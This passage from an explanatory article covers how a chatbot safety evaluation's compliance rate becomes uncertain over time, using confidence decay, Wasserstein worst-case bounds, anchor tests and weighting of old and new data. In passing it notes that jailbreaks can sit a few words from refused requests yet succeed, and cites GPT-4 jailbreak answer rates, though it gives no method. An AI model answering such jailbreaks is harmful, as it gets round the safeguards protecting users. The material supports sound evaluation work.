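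Srivastava and Sah describe the curve as illustrative, not derived, and acknowledge that evidence often loses its value suddenly or unevenly. Confidence can also rise over time, as it did for Anthropic's February conclusion about Opus 4.6. Srivastava and Sah expect confidence to fall to the level it would have without any evidence, but in their formula it falls to zero, which is a small inconsistency unless confidence without evidence is also zero.

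Their "confidence" measures whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the chatbot's compliance rate is still close to 2%, and it can't be converted into a range for that rate. The score might help an organisation decide which of its systems to retest first, but estimating how harmful the chatbot might be in September requires one of the other approaches.

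### Worst-case bounds

If nobody can say how likely different changes are, an evaluator can set a limit on how fast the system changes and calculate the worst outcome within that limit. *Wasserstein distance* is one way to express the limit. It's the smallest average distance over which we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another:

*W*₁(*P*, *Q*) = minimum, over all ways of pairing outcomes from *P* with outcomes from *Q*, of the average |*x* − *y*|

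Suppose a grader rates each answer from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). In March, 98% of answers score 0 and 2% score 10. Later, 95% score 0 and 5% score 10. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 3% of the probability by 10 points, so the distance is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. If that 3% had moved only from 0 to 1, the distance would have been 0.03.

The average score can't change by more than the Wasserstein distance between the old and new score distributions. If the distribution moves by at most ρ each month, the average after *t* months is within ρ*t* of its old value. For a pass-or-fail test, a limit on the distance is a limit on the change in the pass rate.

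For the March test, the table compares a random walk with a worst-case limit of 1 percentage point per month. The worst-case column extends the sampling interval by that limit in both directions.

| Time since the test | Sampling error only | Random walk (*s* = 0.25 per month) | Worst case (at most 1 point per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.3% to 3.1% | 1.3% to 3.1% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 1 month | 1.3% to 3.1% | 1.0% to 3.8% | 0.3% to 4.1% |
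| 3 months | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.8% to 5.1% | 0% to 6.1% |
| 6 months | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.6% to 6.8% | 0% to 9.1% |
| 12 months | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0% to 15.1% |

In a random walk, steps in opposite directions partly cancel out. In the worst case, every step goes the same way, so the allowance for change grows in proportion to time.

This range includes the invented chatbot's true rate in June, but the assumption behind the range was false, because the rate rose by 3 points in one day. The allowance that had built up since March happened to be large enough to cover the rise. If the same change had come on 2 March, the rate would have been outside the range for almost two months.

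#### Requests that the old test didn't include

*Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, a political science preprint, uses Wasserstein distance to calculate how the uncertainty of a causal estimate grows over time. Wasserstein distance is most useful when the later data contain something new, because it measures how far the new cases are from the old ones and so doesn't need the support condition that failed in Munger's smartphone example. In the preprint's empirical example, effects tended to vary over time by more than the statistical uncertainty that researchers had reported.

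For a chatbot, an evaluator would have to define a distance between requests and assume that similar requests have similar compliance rates. That assumption is weakest for the requests that matter most to safety, such as jailbreaks. A jailbreak may differ by only a few words from a request the chatbot refuses, so most measures would place the two close together, yet the chatbot may answer the jailbreak. A distance that placed them far apart would avoid this error, but to define it the evaluator would already have to know about the jailbreak.

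#### Using other tests as anchors

If an evaluator knows only a limit on how fast outcomes can change, elapsed time adds uncertainty that more old data can't remove. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) studies how to carry the result of a randomised trial to another date. It shows that if all we know is that outcomes change by at most *L* per unit of time, the range of possible effects is at least 2*L* times the gap to the nearest trial, however many participants that trial had.

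Their solution is to use other trials as anchors. If an organisation has run some different trial on both dates, the change in its result can be used to adjust the result of interest:

estimated later result = old result × (later anchor result / old anchor result)

Suppose an evaluator can't repeat the chatbot's 1,000-request test in June but ran a small set of other requests in both months. If compliance with those requests rose from 4% to 10%, the estimate for the main test would rise by the same factor, from 2% to 5%.

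This assumes that time multiplies both results by the same factor. The early GPT-4 data provide a rough check. Between March and June 2023, the share of plain sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Using these questions as the anchor and multiplying the 78% jailbreak answer rate by the same factor predicts a rate of about 19% for June, but the actual rate was 31%. The prediction was in the right direction but overstated the fall. Anchors therefore work best when they resemble the main test. A few hundred anchor requests would also add a lot of sampling error at rates this low.

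### Combining old and new tests

An evaluator who runs a small new test might want to add the old data to it to get a larger sample. More data reduce sampling error, but old data may describe a system that has since changed. If the only change is random drift, the best weight for the old result is

weight on the old result = *V*(new) / [*V*(old) + drift variance + *V*(new)]

where *V* is the sampling variance of each result. Suppose the evaluator follows the 1,000 requests of 1 March with 250 requests on 1 June, and the rate drifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per month. The table gives the standard error of three estimates of the June rate.

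| Estimate of the June rate | Weight on March | Standard error with drift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| June test alone | 0% | 0.89 |
| All 1,250 answers counted equally | 80% | 0.80 |
| Best weights | 45% | 0.65 |

Counting all the answers equally gives a slightly better estimate than ignoring the March test, but the ordinary formula would give that estimate a standard error of only 0.40 points, half the true value. If the provider replaced the model between the tests and the June test finds the new rate of 5%, counting all the answers equally gives an estimate of 2.6%, and even the best weights for drift give 3.6%. An evaluator who knows about the replacement should drop the March data from the estimate.

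Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, work out the same trade-off for a long series of past observations, using a limit on Wasserstein drift. They measure the gain from more data with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights)

Twelve monthly results with equal weights have an effective sample size of 12. If one result gets all the weight, the effective sample size is 1. The cost is the average age of the data multiplied by ρ, the most that the distribution can move in one step. If an analyst gives equal weight to the latest observations and ignores the rest, the best number to include is about

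(2ε/ρ − 1) / 3

where ε is the size of error that the analyst allows for. If ε is six times the largest monthly change, the formula gives 3.7, and the best whole number is four months of data. If the system changes half as fast, the best number is eight months.

Weights that decline in a straight line do better than a sudden cutoff. Over five months, for example, the weights would be 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%, from newest to oldest. If ρ is above zero, the error can't shrink to zero, however long the history is.

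Keehan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that has to order stock while demand changes. Counting all past data equally worked best when demand was nearly stable and worst when it changed quickly, which is when their weights worked best. The theory assumes that the analyst knows ρ. In practice, the analyst chooses it by checking which value would have worked best on past data, which an evaluator with two or three tests can't do.

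Their limit is also stricter than an ordinary Wasserstein limit, because it restricts how far each outcome can move instead of the average movement. A pass-or-fail answer can only stay the same or flip completely, so a limit tight enough to be useful would rule out any change in the rate. The method is better suited to graded scores or a series of monthly rates.

### When there is only one test

An evaluator who has tested a system once can't estimate τ, a drift rate or λ from the result. They can still report the ordinary interval with its date and add a range of plausible change, as long as readers can see which part comes from data and which part is assumed. For the March test, the statement might be:

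The compliance rate was 2.0% on 1 March 2026 (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%, sampling error only). If it changes by no more than 1 percentage point per month, it will be between 0% and 9.1% on 1 September. This range does not apply if the provider replaces the model or changes its safety filter.

The evaluator should explain where the limit of 1 point comes from. Repeated tests of earlier versions of the same chatbot would be the best source, followed by tests of similar services. If neither exists, the evaluator should say that the limit is a judgement. GPT-4's answer rate on sensitive questions fell by 16 points in three months between two versions, which is more than 5 points per month. A limit of 1 point is therefore plausible only while the version stays the same.

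Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by spreading a planned test over several days. Sending 250 requests on each of four days within a month would give them a rough idea of short-term variation without adding requests to the original test, but not of how the rate might change over half a year.

A buyer who doesn't trust anyone's limit can instead calculate how much change would overturn a decision. Parikh and colleagues recommend a similar figure, which they call a breakdown value, for their own assumption about time. Suppose the company in the chatbot example accepts compliance rates up to 4%. The March interval ends at 3.1%, which leaves a margin of 0.9 points. If the company relies on the result for six months, a steady rise of 0.15 points per month would use up that margin. If it relies on the result only until June, the rise would have to be 0.3 points per month. The company then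 has to decide whether it can rule out a rise that fast, which it can do without predicting the exact rate.
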